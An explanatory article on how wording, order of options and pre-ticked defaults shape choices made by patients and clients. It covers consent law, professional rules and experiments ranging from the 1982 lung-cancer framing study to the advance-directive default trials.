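# Framing effects in how professionals present options to patients and clients

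## Who decides and who describes the options

A framing effect is a change in what people choose caused by how the options are described, not by the options themselves. Framing effects matter a good deal in professional advice because the person with the right to choose relies on someone else for most of the description. Patients decide whether to have surgery, clients whether to settle or go to trial, and investors whether to buy a fund. But the doctor, lawyer or financial adviser knows the options better, and so usually chooses the wording and the order, and often recommends an option. AI systems that people consult about their health, money or legal problems now do some of this too.

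### The right to choose and the duty to explain

In medicine, the patient's role is to consent or refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a doctor may not legitimately carry out a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body without her sufficiently informed and voluntary agreement, even if the intervention aims to help her and physicians recommend it. A patient with no medical training can therefore veto the plan of several experts. Over the twentieth century, this arrangement replaced the older assumption that the doctor knows best. A common defence is that patients are usually the best judges of their own good, and that medicine touches matters of value and faith on which physicians have no special expertise.

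The same principle now applies in British law. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (The National Archives, 2015), Lord Kerr and Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court reasoned that an adult of sound mind may decide which of the available treatments to undergo, if any. Her doctor must take reasonable care to make her aware of reasonable alternatives and of material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in her position would probably consider significant. The judges declined to let doctors' customary practice determine what must be disclosed, since practice might differ merely because some doctors thought they owed their patients less respect than others did. Poole (2016) writes in *A common law right to autonomy of treatment* that the surgeon therefore has a duty to advise and the patient has a right to decide.

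In 2023, in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the same court held that a doctor may still rely on responsible medical opinion in judging whether an alternative treatment is reasonable, and so whether to discuss it at all, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains. The doctor therefore decides which treatments the patient can choose from, within the limits of responsible medical opinion.

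Under the General Medical Council's *Decision making and consent*, the current professional rules for doctors in the United Kingdom, doctors must give patients the information they want or need about each option, including doing nothing, and must try to keep it objective. They should also watch for their own preferences influencing their advice and choice of words. Doctors may recommend a treatment, but they must give reasons, share information about the reasonable alternatives and not pressure the patient to agree.

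American rules for lawyers separate decisions about the client's goals from decisions about how to reach them. Under Rule 1.2 of the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct*, which closely follows the model text in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must abide by the client's decision whether to settle. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. The lawyer only has to consult the client about how to reach the client's goals, and according to the official comment on the rule, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical matters.

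A companion rule, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.4 Communication*, requires lawyers to explain a matter as far as the client reasonably needs to make informed decisions. A lawyer must also promptly pass on the substance of a settlement offer or plea bargain, unless the client has already decided how to answer, and in litigation should explain the prospects of success. The rule does not specify wording or order, so a lawyer can comply by telling a client either that he has a 60% chance of winning or that he has a 40% chance of losing. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) also requires solicitors to put clients in a position to make informed decisions about their options, and leaves the phrasing to the solicitor.

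Who makes the decision varies more in investment advice. Some investors let their adviser trade for them, while others hear recommendations and decide on each purchase themselves. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expects professionals to weigh an investment's expected returns and potential losses, and always its costs, before recommending it, according to the SEC's *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*. The SEC's *Form CRS Relationship Summary; Amendments to Form ADV* also requires firms to give each retail investor a short summary of their services, fees and conflicts of interest. The headings and their order are prescribed, but most of the wording is the firm's own. The summary helps the investor decide whether to hire the firm, but it does not prescribe what the adviser later says about what to buy.

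### One operation, presented five ways

Suppose a patient with a failing heart valve can choose between an operation and tablets. The treatments and figures here are fictional. Of every 100 people who have the operation, 90 survive it, and the survivors can usually climb a flight of stairs again without stopping for breath. The tablets avoid the risk of dying during the operation, but the breathlessness slowly gets worse.

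A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. The two descriptions are equivalent because anyone who hears one can work out the other. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England, advises clinicians to give both figures, for instance that a treatment will succeed for 97 people out of 100 and fail for 3.

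Two descriptions are equivalent only if each can be inferred from the other, and a fair amount of what people loosely call framing does not meet that standard. NICE also tells clinicians, for example, to say that a risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 rather than that it doubles. A listener who hears the figures can tell that the risk doubles, but one who hears only "doubles" cannot work out the figures, because the word leaves out how small the risk was to begin with.

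A presentation that fails this test often does so through selective emphasis, which means stressing some true facts over others, so that the content changes as well as the wording. The surgeon might spend ten minutes on patients who were back in their gardens by summer and one sentence on those who died. A colleague might do the reverse, and neither would be lying. Some selection is unavoidable. The General Medical Council accepts that no doctor could reasonably share every possible side effect and complication. It asks doctors to tailor the discussion to what matters to the patient, which requires finding out what that is.

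An order effect is a change in choice caused by the sequence in which someone presents options, benefits or risks. The surgeon can mention the ten deaths before or after the stairs, and describe the tablets before or after the operation. The sequence adds no facts if the patient takes everything in, but if she stops listening at the word "die", it determines which facts reach her, and there is then little difference between changing the order and changing the content.

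The default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. An operation cannot strictly be a default, since a surgeon may not operate on a capable adult who has not consented. But a clinic can come close by booking a date for the operation and asking the patient to ring if she does not want it, instead of asking her to ring if she wants to book. Legal cases also have defaults. If a client never answers a settlement offer, it usually lapses and the case continues towards trial.

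A recommendation is a professional's statement, open or implied, of which option to take. "I would have the operation" is an open recommendation. "Let's find you a date for theatre" is an implied one, and is easy to miss because the surgeon has not claimed that surgery is better. Under a comment in the rules published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a lawyer generally need not offer advice until the client asks, but may volunteer it when doing so appears to be in the client's interest. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or programs that set out options and outcomes. Under NICE's definition, they do not advise people to choose one option over another.

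### Why following a recommendation can be reasonable

These five should not be lumped together as "influence". Suppose the patient accepts the operation when told that 90 of 100 survive, but would have refused it if told that 10 of 100 die. She may read something into the surgeon's decision to mention the survivors, but both descriptions state the same facts about the operation, and it is hard to see how those facts could justify opposite choices.

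A recommendation can carry information, because the surgeon has examined the patient's heart and seen how many other patients fared. How much his advice should move her depends on how well he distinguishes the people who will benefit from those who won't. Suppose that, among 100 patients like her, surgery is the better choice for 50 and tablets are better for the other 50. If the surgeon recommends surgery to 45 of the first group and 10 of the second, 45 of his 55 recommendations for surgery are right. A patient who started at even odds and hears him recommend surgery should now put the chance that it is better for her at about 82%. If he recommends surgery to all 100, she should stay at 50%, because his advice doesn't depend on her condition. Evidence that patients follow recommendations is therefore not, by itself, a reason to criticize either the patients or the doctors. That judgment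 would also require knowing how good the advice was and whether the patients could tell.

Emphasis, order and defaults fall somewhere in between. A patient who hears more about life after surgery may change her mind because she has learned something. A patient whom the clinic has already booked in may take the booking as a hint about what the doctors think best, and then the default works partly as a recommendation. Researchers who change several of these things at once, say by pairing the survival figure with an encouraging remark, cannot tell which change affected the patients' choices.

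Recommendations are also limited in preference-sensitive decisions, where the best option depends on the person's values as well as the facts. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick, 2009) gives the example of a woman with early breast cancer who must choose between removal of the breast and surgery that conserves it. Death rates after the two operations are roughly similar, but quality of life differs, and women vary in how much they care about keeping the breast, body image, sexuality and the chance that the cancer returns locally. If a surgeon recommends an operation without asking about these preferences, the woman learns little about which one is better for her, however skilled the surgeon is.

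Elwyn and colleagues contrast preference-sensitive decisions with "effective care", such as controlling high blood pressure, where strong evidence shows that benefit outweighs harm and the clinician's job is closer to explaining and encouraging. *How to integrate individual patient values and preferences in clinical practice guidelines* raises the possibility that every decision is preference-sensitive, since a patient can always choose to do nothing, though some decisions are plainly more so than others. Patients may never learn which kind of decision they face. Elwyn and colleagues note that specialists accept the blood test for prostate cancer as a preference-sensitive choice, but in practice neither doctors nor patients treat it as one. If a doctor presents the test as routine, the patient may not realise that he has a choice, even though the doctor has said nothing false about the risks.

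### Who has decided, and how researchers can find out

When a choice depends on how the options are presented, it can be unclear who made it. In the heart valve example, the patient signed the form, and only she had the right to. Yet if she would have refused had the surgeon mentioned deaths instead of survivors, he seems to have had some control over the outcome, whether or not he meant to use it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over which option is chosen. Philosophers ask whether consent is still valid when it depends on wording.

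How much framing undermines a patient's right to decide depends partly on the size of the effect. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept an operation under one wording, and 50 of 100 similar people accept it under another. Then at least about 10 people in every 100 would have chosen differently under the other wording. The true number could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out in the totals. An effect of that size would trouble a surgeon, but the patient's right to decide would still be meaningful. It might not be if the wording moved acceptance from 90 to 10.

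Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. In a vignette experiment, people imagine a situation and say what they would choose, as volunteers did in a well-known 1982 experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Because researchers can assign the versions at random and hold everything else fixed, such an experiment can show that wording alone changes answers, but not that frightened people with a real tumour would respond the same way. A trial with real decisions also assigns presentations at random, but its participants live with the result, so it can show whether actual choices change. Recordings of consultations show what professionals say to real patients and clients, and how often, but they cannot readily show what the person would have chosen if the professional had put things differently. In an audit visit, a trained actor brings the same invented story to many professionals, which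 can reveal how much their advice varies for the same case.

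## Experiments with survival and mortality wording

A lung cancer experiment is still the usual evidence that wording alone can change a medical choice. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy.

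Surgery kills some people straight away, but more of those who have it are alive five years later. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reprints the figures, which show the outcomes for 100 people at three points in time.

| Of 100 people treated | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
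| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Some respondents read only how many patients survived, and others read only how many died. Macchi and Zulato report that 75% of the first group chose surgery, compared with 58% of the second. Most people in both groups chose surgery, but a gap of 17 percentage points is large when the two descriptions give the same information.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether they named the treatments and whether they gave the results as cumulative percentages, as above, or as life expectancy. Respondents chose surgery more often when they knew it was surgery, and also when they saw life expectancy. I doubt that either result belongs with the survival result, because both changes altered the information respondents received.

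A reader may associate the word "surgery" with people she knows who had an operation, or with a belief that it is best to cut a tumour out. Life expectancy is an average over everyone treated, so nobody can detect the ten early deaths from it.

All of these effects appeared among the physicians as well as the patients and students. Figures for physicians alone are harder to establish. *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, a web page that retells the experiment from Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery under survival wording and 50% under mortality wording. But it mentions only the one-month figures, and if the physicians saw nothing else, they had no five-year benefit to weigh against the early deaths. The effect on physicians matters for professional advice because the person who words the options for a patient may already have reacted to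 someone else's wording.

### Readers who added up the deaths

Nearly forty years later, Macchi and Zulato gave the same text in Italian to 150 students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. A third studied medicine, a third statistics and the rest other subjects. Surgery was chosen by 81.3% of students under survival wording and 20.0% under death wording. This 61-point gap is more than three times the original one. It appeared in all three groups and was, if anything, largest among the statistics students.

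Some of the students thought aloud, and their remarks suggest that they misread cumulative totals as separate groups of deaths. The 32 people who "will have died by one year" after surgery include the 10 who died during treatment, but these students took them for 32 further deaths. One student added up the deaths from surgery (10, 32 and 66) and got 108 out of 100, then did the same for radiation and got 101. The student remarked that this could not be right, but still chose radiation.

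This mistake reverses the ranking of the treatments. After five years, 66 surgery patients and 78 radiation patients have died, but a reader who adds up the figures gets 108 and 101, so surgery looks deadlier. The survival wording doesn't encourage the same error, because anyone alive at five years was obviously alive at one.

In an experiment with another 180 students, Macchi and Zulato rewrote the death version so that adding the numbers gave the correct death toll. It said that 10 die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. With this wording, 71.1% chose surgery, compared with 73.3% for a matching survival version. Among students in the same experiment who read the 1982 wording, 22.2% chose surgery with the death version and 64.4% with the survival version.

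They then tested three mortality wordings on 430 people online. Surgery was chosen by 17.0% of those who read the 1982 text, 68.5% of those who read the "more" text and 59.1% of those who read how many people died in each interval. About half of the readers of the 1982 text said its numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of the others. Of those who chose radiation after reading the 1982 text, 45.3% gave long-term results as their reason, although radiation's long-term results are worse than surgery's.

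Many of the Italian readers misunderstood the death version. They thought surgery killed more people, so avoiding it was sensible. The usual reading of the 1982 experiment is instead that people understood both statements of the same facts and still chose differently. A doctor whose patients misunderstand the risks in this way has failed to inform them, which is a serious problem but easier to fix than preferences that shift with the wording.

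It is too early to dismiss the original finding, though. In 1982, 58% chose surgery under the death wording, compared with about a fifth of the Italians, so the misreading was probably less common in the original sample. It could still account for the 17-point gap in 1982, since a smaller gap requires fewer confused readers, but there is no way to tell from the published percentages how many there were.

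The test of the corrected wording was also small. With 45 students per version, the margin of error on the difference between 73.3% and 71.1% is about 18 points either way. The experiment is good evidence that the cumulative format caused much of the Italian gap, but it cannot rule out a remaining effect as big as the one in 1982. Two older tests gave deaths by interval. Macchi and Zulato note that Almashat and colleagues found a framing effect in one and that Tengs, in a master's thesis, found none in the other.

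There is also some evidence of a framing effect when the death figures add up correctly. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, analysed answers from 404 first-year medical students in China. In the death version, 50 of 100 surgical patients die from the operation and 10 of the 50 survivors die within five years. Of 100 radiation patients, none die during treatment and 80 die within five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery).

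Students advising a patient averaged 3.41 under survival wording and 2.16 under death wording. Those choosing for themselves averaged 2.64 and 2.28, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between advising and choosing is uncertain, because Peng and colleagues call it significant in their abstract but not significant in their results. The shift among the advisers is still substantial, and double counting cannot explain it.

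### What the pooled studies show

The most quoted pooled estimate comes from a systematic review by Moxey and colleagues. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) summarises the review's finding that people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery under survival wording as under death wording (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). If 50 people in 100 choose surgery after reading about deaths, then about 75 would choose it after reading about survivors.

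The interval is narrow, but the estimate rests on five comparisons from four studies. If those studies reused the 1982 cumulative death figures, pooling them would not have averaged out any misreading of the figures. Moxey and colleagues also found weaker effects in studies with a lower risk of bias and in studies of actual decisions, and no significant effect on decisions about immunization.

Survival wording doesn't always make people keener on treatment. Carling and colleagues ran a registered trial online with the Norwegian Broadcasting Company. The 1,528 adults who took part, most of them presumably viewers of a weekly health programme, imagined being a 40-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some read that 930 of 1,000 such men avoid cardiovascular disease over ten years without tablets, and 944 with them. Others read that 70 develop it without tablets, and 56 with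 them. Of those who read about staying well, 55.9% chose the tablets, compared with 66.4% of those who read about falling ill.

This is the reverse of the surgery result. One explanation Carling and colleagues offer is that a fall from 70 to 56 looks bigger than a rise from 930 to 944. McNeil and colleagues explained their result similarly, saying that the difference between 0% and 10% dying feels larger than the difference between 100% and 90% surviving. If that is right, negative wording makes a difference look larger whether it counts against the treatment, as early deaths do for surgery, or in its favour, as prevented illness does for blood pressure tablets. A surgeon who wanted a patient to accept an operation would then describe the chance of survival, while a family doctor who wanted a patient to take tablets would describe the risk of stroke.

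The Norwegian trial also shows how the effect of wording compares with that of people's own values, because participants first rated how much they cared about avoiding disease, side effects and inconvenience. For someone at the lower quartile of these ratings, who gave the benefits relatively little weight, the fitted model predicts a 46% chance of accepting tablets under positive wording and 54% under negative wording. At the upper quartile, the figures are 64% and 77%. Moving between the quartiles therefore changed the prediction by about 20 points, compared with 8 to 13 points for changing the wording.

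Information had an even larger effect. Among participants who at first read nothing about benefits or harms, 80.3% said they would take the tablets. After all participants had read a fuller account that included all the presentations, 46.9% said they would.

In the broadest review, *Framing of health information messages*, Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) are more sceptical about framing. The review was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. According to Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, it covers 35 studies with 16,342 participants, from searches that ended in October 2007. It includes descriptions of a single fact in terms of survival or mortality, for example, and messages about the gains from doing something, such as having a screening test, or the losses from not doing it.

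Akl and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals vary, and classed a difference of about 0.3 as small. Across sixteen studies of gain and loss messages, the difference in behaviour was 0.06, and the confidence interval included zero. Only one study of survival and mortality descriptions measured behaviour, and it found a difference of 0.09, which was also compatible with zero. The reviewers concluded that framing may have little if any consistent effect on health consumers' behaviour.

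The Cochrane review found no consistent effect, but it also reports differences between the studies that the reviewers could not explain, and suggests that framing may work under conditions nobody has yet identified. An average near zero could mean that wording never matters, or that it pushes people towards some treatments and away from others, as the surgery and blood pressure results suggest. The two reviews also mostly measured different things. Moxey and colleagues' figure of 1.51 describes choices between surgery and another treatment, while most of the behaviour data in the Cochrane review come from gain and loss messages.

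Some individual trials found little or no effect. Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020), in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, gave 91 first-year medical students in Croatia three short summaries of medical evidence. One version described a treatment as effective for 4 out of 10 people, for example, and the other described it as ineffective for 6 out of 10. On a scale from 3 to 30, readiness to use the treatments averaged 16.6 with the positive version and 17.1 with the negative one. The confidence interval includes an advantage of at most about 1.4 points for positive wording, so a large effect in the expected direction is unlikely. But the students rated treatments for common health problems one at a time and did not have to weigh an early risk of death against a later benefit.

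In *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care to the Family Members*, Gong, Xiao and colleagues (2018) asked 572 inpatients and relatives at a Beijing hospital to imagine a birth at 23 weeks. In the scenario, intensive care would save 25 babies in 100, some with severe disabilities, and comfort care would save none. Everyone answered four times, once before and once after a detailed description of the treatments, with figures given per 100 babies and per 77,000.

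Gong and colleagues report a framing effect for only one of the four questions, where 94.6% chose intensive care under survival wording and 87.7% under death wording. An error in that question as printed means the two versions are not equivalent. The survival version implies that 7,700 of the surviving babies would have severe disabilities, while the death version gives 770. The error is unlikely to have produced the effect, because fewer disabilities should make intensive care more attractive, yet fewer people chose it under death wording. The detailed description made more difference than the wording, lowering the share who chose intensive care by 9 to 13 percentage points under either wording.

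### Relative and absolute risk

A patient can convert a survival percentage into a death percentage, but she often can't work out the absolute change in her risk from a relative one. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 5 in 1,000 people to 4 in 1,000. The absolute reduction is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The relative reduction is 1 in 5, so the claim "20% fewer deaths" in a leaflet would be true. Doctors would have to treat 1,000 people to prevent one death, a figure known as the number needed to treat.

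A different drug might reduce deaths from 500 in 1,000 to 400. That is also 20% fewer deaths, but treating ten people with this drug prevents one death. Someone who hears only "20% fewer" cannot tell which drug she is being offered, and might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. The relative figure is therefore selective emphasis, for the same reason as the word "doubles" in NICE's advice to clinicians.

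Describing a treatment's benefit as a relative reduction in risk seems to make people more likely to choose it. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2003 experiment by Chao and colleagues, who asked healthy volunteers whether they would add chemotherapy to surgery and the drug tamoxifen. The volunteers read about the survival benefit as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction, a gain in survival or a number needed to treat. Those who read the relative figure were more likely to favour chemotherapy. Among the volunteers who chose chemotherapy, those who had read the relative figure also understood the benefit less accurately than those who had read the other formats.

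I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a postal experiment in which researchers sent an invented drug trial to 1,431 doctors in Geneva and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients. Just over half of the doctors and about two thirds of the patients replied. In one version, 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old one. The same result can be expressed as death rates of 4% and 6%, or as a relative reduction in deaths of a third. The format biased doctors and patients to a similar degree, and both judged most accurately when they saw the survival, mortality and relative figures together.

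### Giving both wordings at once

If a single wording can tilt a choice, one remedy is to give both the survival and death figures, as NICE advises. Researchers have tested this since at least 1985, when O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues compared survival, death and mixed wordings among 208 visitors to a cancer institute and 216 nursing students in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*. They traced the effect mainly to whether the word "survive" appeared. Mixed descriptions also contain that word, which suggests that people given both figures responded much like those given only the survival figure.

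Several later experiments fit that pattern. Van de Water and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by O'Connor in which people found a more toxic but more effective cancer treatment less desirable under death wording than under survival or mixed wording. Peng and colleagues report that Armstrong and colleagues found that people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those who saw survival curves or both. In Peng and colleagues' own experiment, students advising a patient averaged 3.03 with both wordings, closer to the 3.41 for survival wording than to the 2.16 for death wording.

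But Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found the opposite. They used the lung cancer data without naming the disease, and patients who saw both survival and mortality figures preferred the option one would expect from people who saw only mortality figures. This may be because their respondents were patients, while O'Connor and colleagues had tested visitors and students, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

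Tang and Chooi (2021), in *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing*, reviewed 12 studies of cancer treatment decisions and concluded that asking people to justify their choice eliminated the framing effect, but mixed wording did not. The timing of the request may matter, since Macchi and Zulato asked their students for reasons only after they had chosen, and found very large framing effects.

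The first wording people read can also affect their choice after they have seen the others. After seeing every presentation in the Norwegian trial, 39.7% of those who had first read about staying well would take the tablets, against 45.8% of those who had first read about falling ill. Carling and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to reverse a decision they have already made. That would be a reason to give both figures before asking a patient what she thinks. In Chao and colleagues' experiment, the differences in choice disappeared once the volunteers had seen all four formats, but they found the four together more confusing than one.

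It is not clear what result would count as a success, because nobody knows which choice people would make without framing. An answer close to the survival group's is therefore not an error in itself. The better argument for giving both figures is that the professional no longer chooses which one to present. A surgeon who always gives both cannot give only the survival figure to patients he would like to operate on and only the mortality figure to the rest.

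### The limits of imagined choices

Most of the people in these experiments did not have the disease in question. Tang and Chooi found a consistent framing effect among people without cancer, but not enough evidence of a robust one among cancer patients. Researchers may have studied too few patients, or people with cancer may consider more than the numbers they are given. In a 2011 experiment by Woodhead and colleagues, as described by van de Water and colleagues, survival wording increased the choice of surgery among participants who relied on the data in the scenario instead of their own experience. Personal experience, such as seeing a brother go through radiation therapy, may make the wording matter less.

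Van de Water and colleagues rated the 1982 experiment, O'Connor's 1989 experiment and the one by Woodhead and colleagues as low in quality. They gave a high rating to one experiment on positive and negative descriptions of treatment, which concerned the choice between amputating a limb and saving it. The positive description compared the saved limb with amputation, while the negative description compared it with the limbs of the general population. The two descriptions gave different facts, so the experiment tested selective emphasis.

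A written scenario also leaves out much of what happens in a consultation. Macchi and Zulato told their students that quality of life would be the same after either treatment, which a real patient could not assume. More than half of the participants in the Norwegian trial were women imagining themselves as a man of 40. Carling and colleagues warn that their results have limited relevance to a conversation between doctor and patient. A reader who is told that 90 of 100 people survive cannot ask how many die, as a patient could.

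Even so, wording may matter as much or more in the clinic. A frightened patient who hears the figures once may find it harder to convert between survival and mortality rates than a student reading them, and she may not think to ask.

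## Experiments on the order of options and on defaults

A professional can keep the wording fixed and still change the order of the options, the order of benefits and risks within each option, or the default. The evidence on these changes is uneven. Researchers have tested defaults on seriously ill patients who were filling in legal documents about their own care. Experiments on whether risks or benefits should come first have mostly used written information and asked readers what they thought of a treatment. There is little medical evidence on the order of treatment options.

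### Which option comes first

Five Wishes is a widely used American form for recording the care people want at the end of life. In each of its three clinical scenarios, the first option listed is to have life support. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) object to this order in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* because people often pick the first option.

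The studies cited for that claim are about opinion surveys. Someone answering a pollster on a subject she has never thought about may well take the first tolerable answer. A patient with lung disease deciding about a ventilator has more reason to read the whole list. She may also assume that a doctor starts with the treatment he thinks best. Being listed first may therefore affect which treatment patients choose, but opinion surveys are poor evidence of how large that effect is.

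### Risks first or benefits first

Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, tested the order of risks and benefits on 685 people in the waiting rooms of primary care doctors. Each person read one of six brochures about one of three treatments for a diseased artery in the neck: aspirin, with low risks and low benefits; an operation on the artery, with high risks and high benefits; or a bypass operation, with high risks and unknown benefits. For each treatment, one brochure gave the risks first and the other gave the benefits first. Participants rated the treatment from 0 to 100 and said whether they would consent to it.

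The order of risks and benefits affected responses to aspirin but made no detectable difference for the two operations. For aspirin, ratings fell by 10.9 points among people who read the risks last, compared with 5.2 points among those who read them first. People who read the risks last were also less likely to consent (odds ratio 2.27). At that odds ratio, if 90 of 100 people would accept aspirin after reading the benefits last, about 80 would accept it after reading the risks last.

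One positive result out of three could be luck. If order never mattered, at least one of three independent tests would still be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time. But the pattern also has a plausible explanation. Readers are unlikely to overlook a serious risk from an operation wherever it appears in a brochure, while they may take in the small risks of aspirin only if they read about them last.

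A second experiment found an order effect in the same direction. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (Ubel, Smith and colleagues, 2010), 663 women at high risk of breast cancer used a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent a first breast cancer but has side effects. Those who learned about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than those who learned about the benefits first.

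A conference abstract by Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues (2006), *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions*, appears to describe the same trial and gives more detail about its design. The aid was online, and the women were 59 years old on average. The researchers varied five features of the aid at once, including the order of risks and benefits. Women who read the risks after the benefits worried more about side effects and believed they were more common. Women who saw diagrams of the risks were less likely to say they would take tamoxifen in the next year, an effect not reported for order.

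Even a clear effect on opinions of tamoxifen may change few decisions, because so few women want to take the drug. HealthDay, a medical news service, reports that only 6% of 632 women who used an online tamoxifen aid studied by Fagerlin's group said they would take it.

Two common explanations for order effects predict opposite results. The first is that early items shape how people interpret later ones. A patient who first reads about the strokes that aspirin prevents may consider the risk of bleeding acceptable, whereas one who first reads about the bleeding may be suspicious of the benefits. If so, putting benefits first should make the treatment more appealing. The second is that people remember late items better, or at least have them freshest in mind when they decide. Putting benefits first should then make the treatment less appealing, because the risks come last.

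The aspirin and tamoxifen results both fit the second explanation, but an experiment published in the *Medical Journal of Australia* as *"Order effect" in the provision of medication information* had the opposite result. Participants rated a medicine more favourably when they read the positive information first, and the article suggests that doctors might therefore present benefits before side effects. Following that advice with the women in the tamoxifen trial would probably have made some of them less willing to take the drug.

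Order also affects what people look at. *Understanding the effect of information presentation order* (2018) reports eye-tracking research in which people who saw a treatment's risks first spent relatively less time looking at its benefits. This difference in attention alone should make treatments look worse when the risks come first, but Bergus and colleagues found the opposite for aspirin. Several processes may operate at once, and their relative influence may depend on how long and how alarming the text is. No one can yet predict which order will favour a given treatment.

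### What balance requires of a decision aid

The tamoxifen trial also suggests a way to reduce order effects. Some of the women received figures for their risk of other serious diseases, such as colon cancer, alongside the figures for breast cancer and tamoxifen. Ubel and colleagues found no order effect on these women's opinions of the drug. Fagerlin and colleagues reported more cautiously that the extra figures decreased order effects on a number of measures. Perhaps a woman who has no idea whether a risk is large judges it by how recently she read about it, and a few comparisons give her a better basis. The extra figures also made women less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen.

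British guidance is more specific about wording than about order. PIF, the Patient Information Forum, gives the same advice as NICE, to present positive and negative figures together. It refers writers to a 2013 review of balance in decision aids and to research suggesting that risk graphics can work better without redundant mortality figures. That research is in tension with the advice to give both figures, since a death rate is redundant for anyone who can work it out from the survival rate, but writers are advised to include both because many people don't work it out.

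A rule about order, such as requiring every decision aid to start with the benefits, would be harder to justify. It would stop writers from choosing the order that favours the treatment they prefer, but it would not make the aids neutral, because the same order might favour one drug and count against another. Developers could instead test both orders on readers before publishing, as Ubel and colleagues did, and add context if the answers differ.

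In *Applying strategies from libertarian paternalism to decision making*, Wheeler, Szymanski and colleagues (2011) proposed that doctors should not give a man the blood test for prostate cancer unless he opts in. Trials at the time disagreed about whether the test saved lives, and they proposed that decision aids should stress its harms while the evidence of benefit remained so weak. They argued partly that existing practice already had a bad default. In a small sample of elderly veterans' medical charts, patients had asked for only 4% of the prostate tests that doctors ordered. This is a fair point about defaults, but an aid that deliberately stresses the harms amounts to a recommendation, and men who read it should be told so.

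### Forms with an option already ticked

An advance directive is a document in which people state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues gave real directives to 132 outpatients in Philadelphia. The patients were at least 50 years old, had incurable diseases of the chest, mostly lung cancer and chronic lung disease, and did not already have a directive.

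Each patient received one of three forms at random, all offering the same choice between care that put comfort first and care that put extending life first. One form had comfort already marked with an X, another had life extension marked, and the standard form had neither marked. Patients could cross out the marked option and initial a different one, and the nurse showed them how. The marked forms also had answers already filled in for questions about five treatments, including feeding tubes and resuscitation.

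Seven years later, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (Halpern, Small and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger trial of the same three kinds of form. The trial enrolled 515 seriously ill patients, about three quarters of them with cancer, at 20 clinics in two Pennsylvania health systems. The table gives the share of patients who chose comfort care in each trial.

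| Patients counted | Comfort marked | Nothing marked | Life extension marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues: completed forms | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues: everyone assigned a form | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| Halpern, Small and colleagues: completed forms | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| Halpern, Small and colleagues: everyone assigned a form | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

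Among patients who completed a form, moving the mark from life extension to comfort raised the share choosing comfort by 34 percentage points in the first trial and 26 (plus or minus about 14) in the second. Choices about particular treatments also differed in the first trial. For example, 54% of patients declined a feeding tube on the comfort form, compared with 26% on the life-extension form. For resuscitation, the figures were 42% and 20%.

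The differences are smaller when the count includes patients who never returned a form, as in the second and fourth rows. The researchers treated these patients as not having chosen comfort. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues call that assumption implausible, and it is implausible as a guess about what the patients wanted. But it better predicts the care they would receive, because hospitals tend to extend life unless someone asks them not to, whichever option was marked on the unreturned form.

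Missing forms matter a good deal in the first trial. Its percentages imply that 20 patients chose comfort on each form, the standard one and the one with comfort already marked. The share choosing comfort was higher on the marked form because only 6 patients returned it with another answer, compared with 13 for the standard form. Some patients who disliked the marked option may not have returned the form, instead of crossing the option out. This is less of a worry in the second trial, where similar shares of each group (51% to 55%) returned a valid form.

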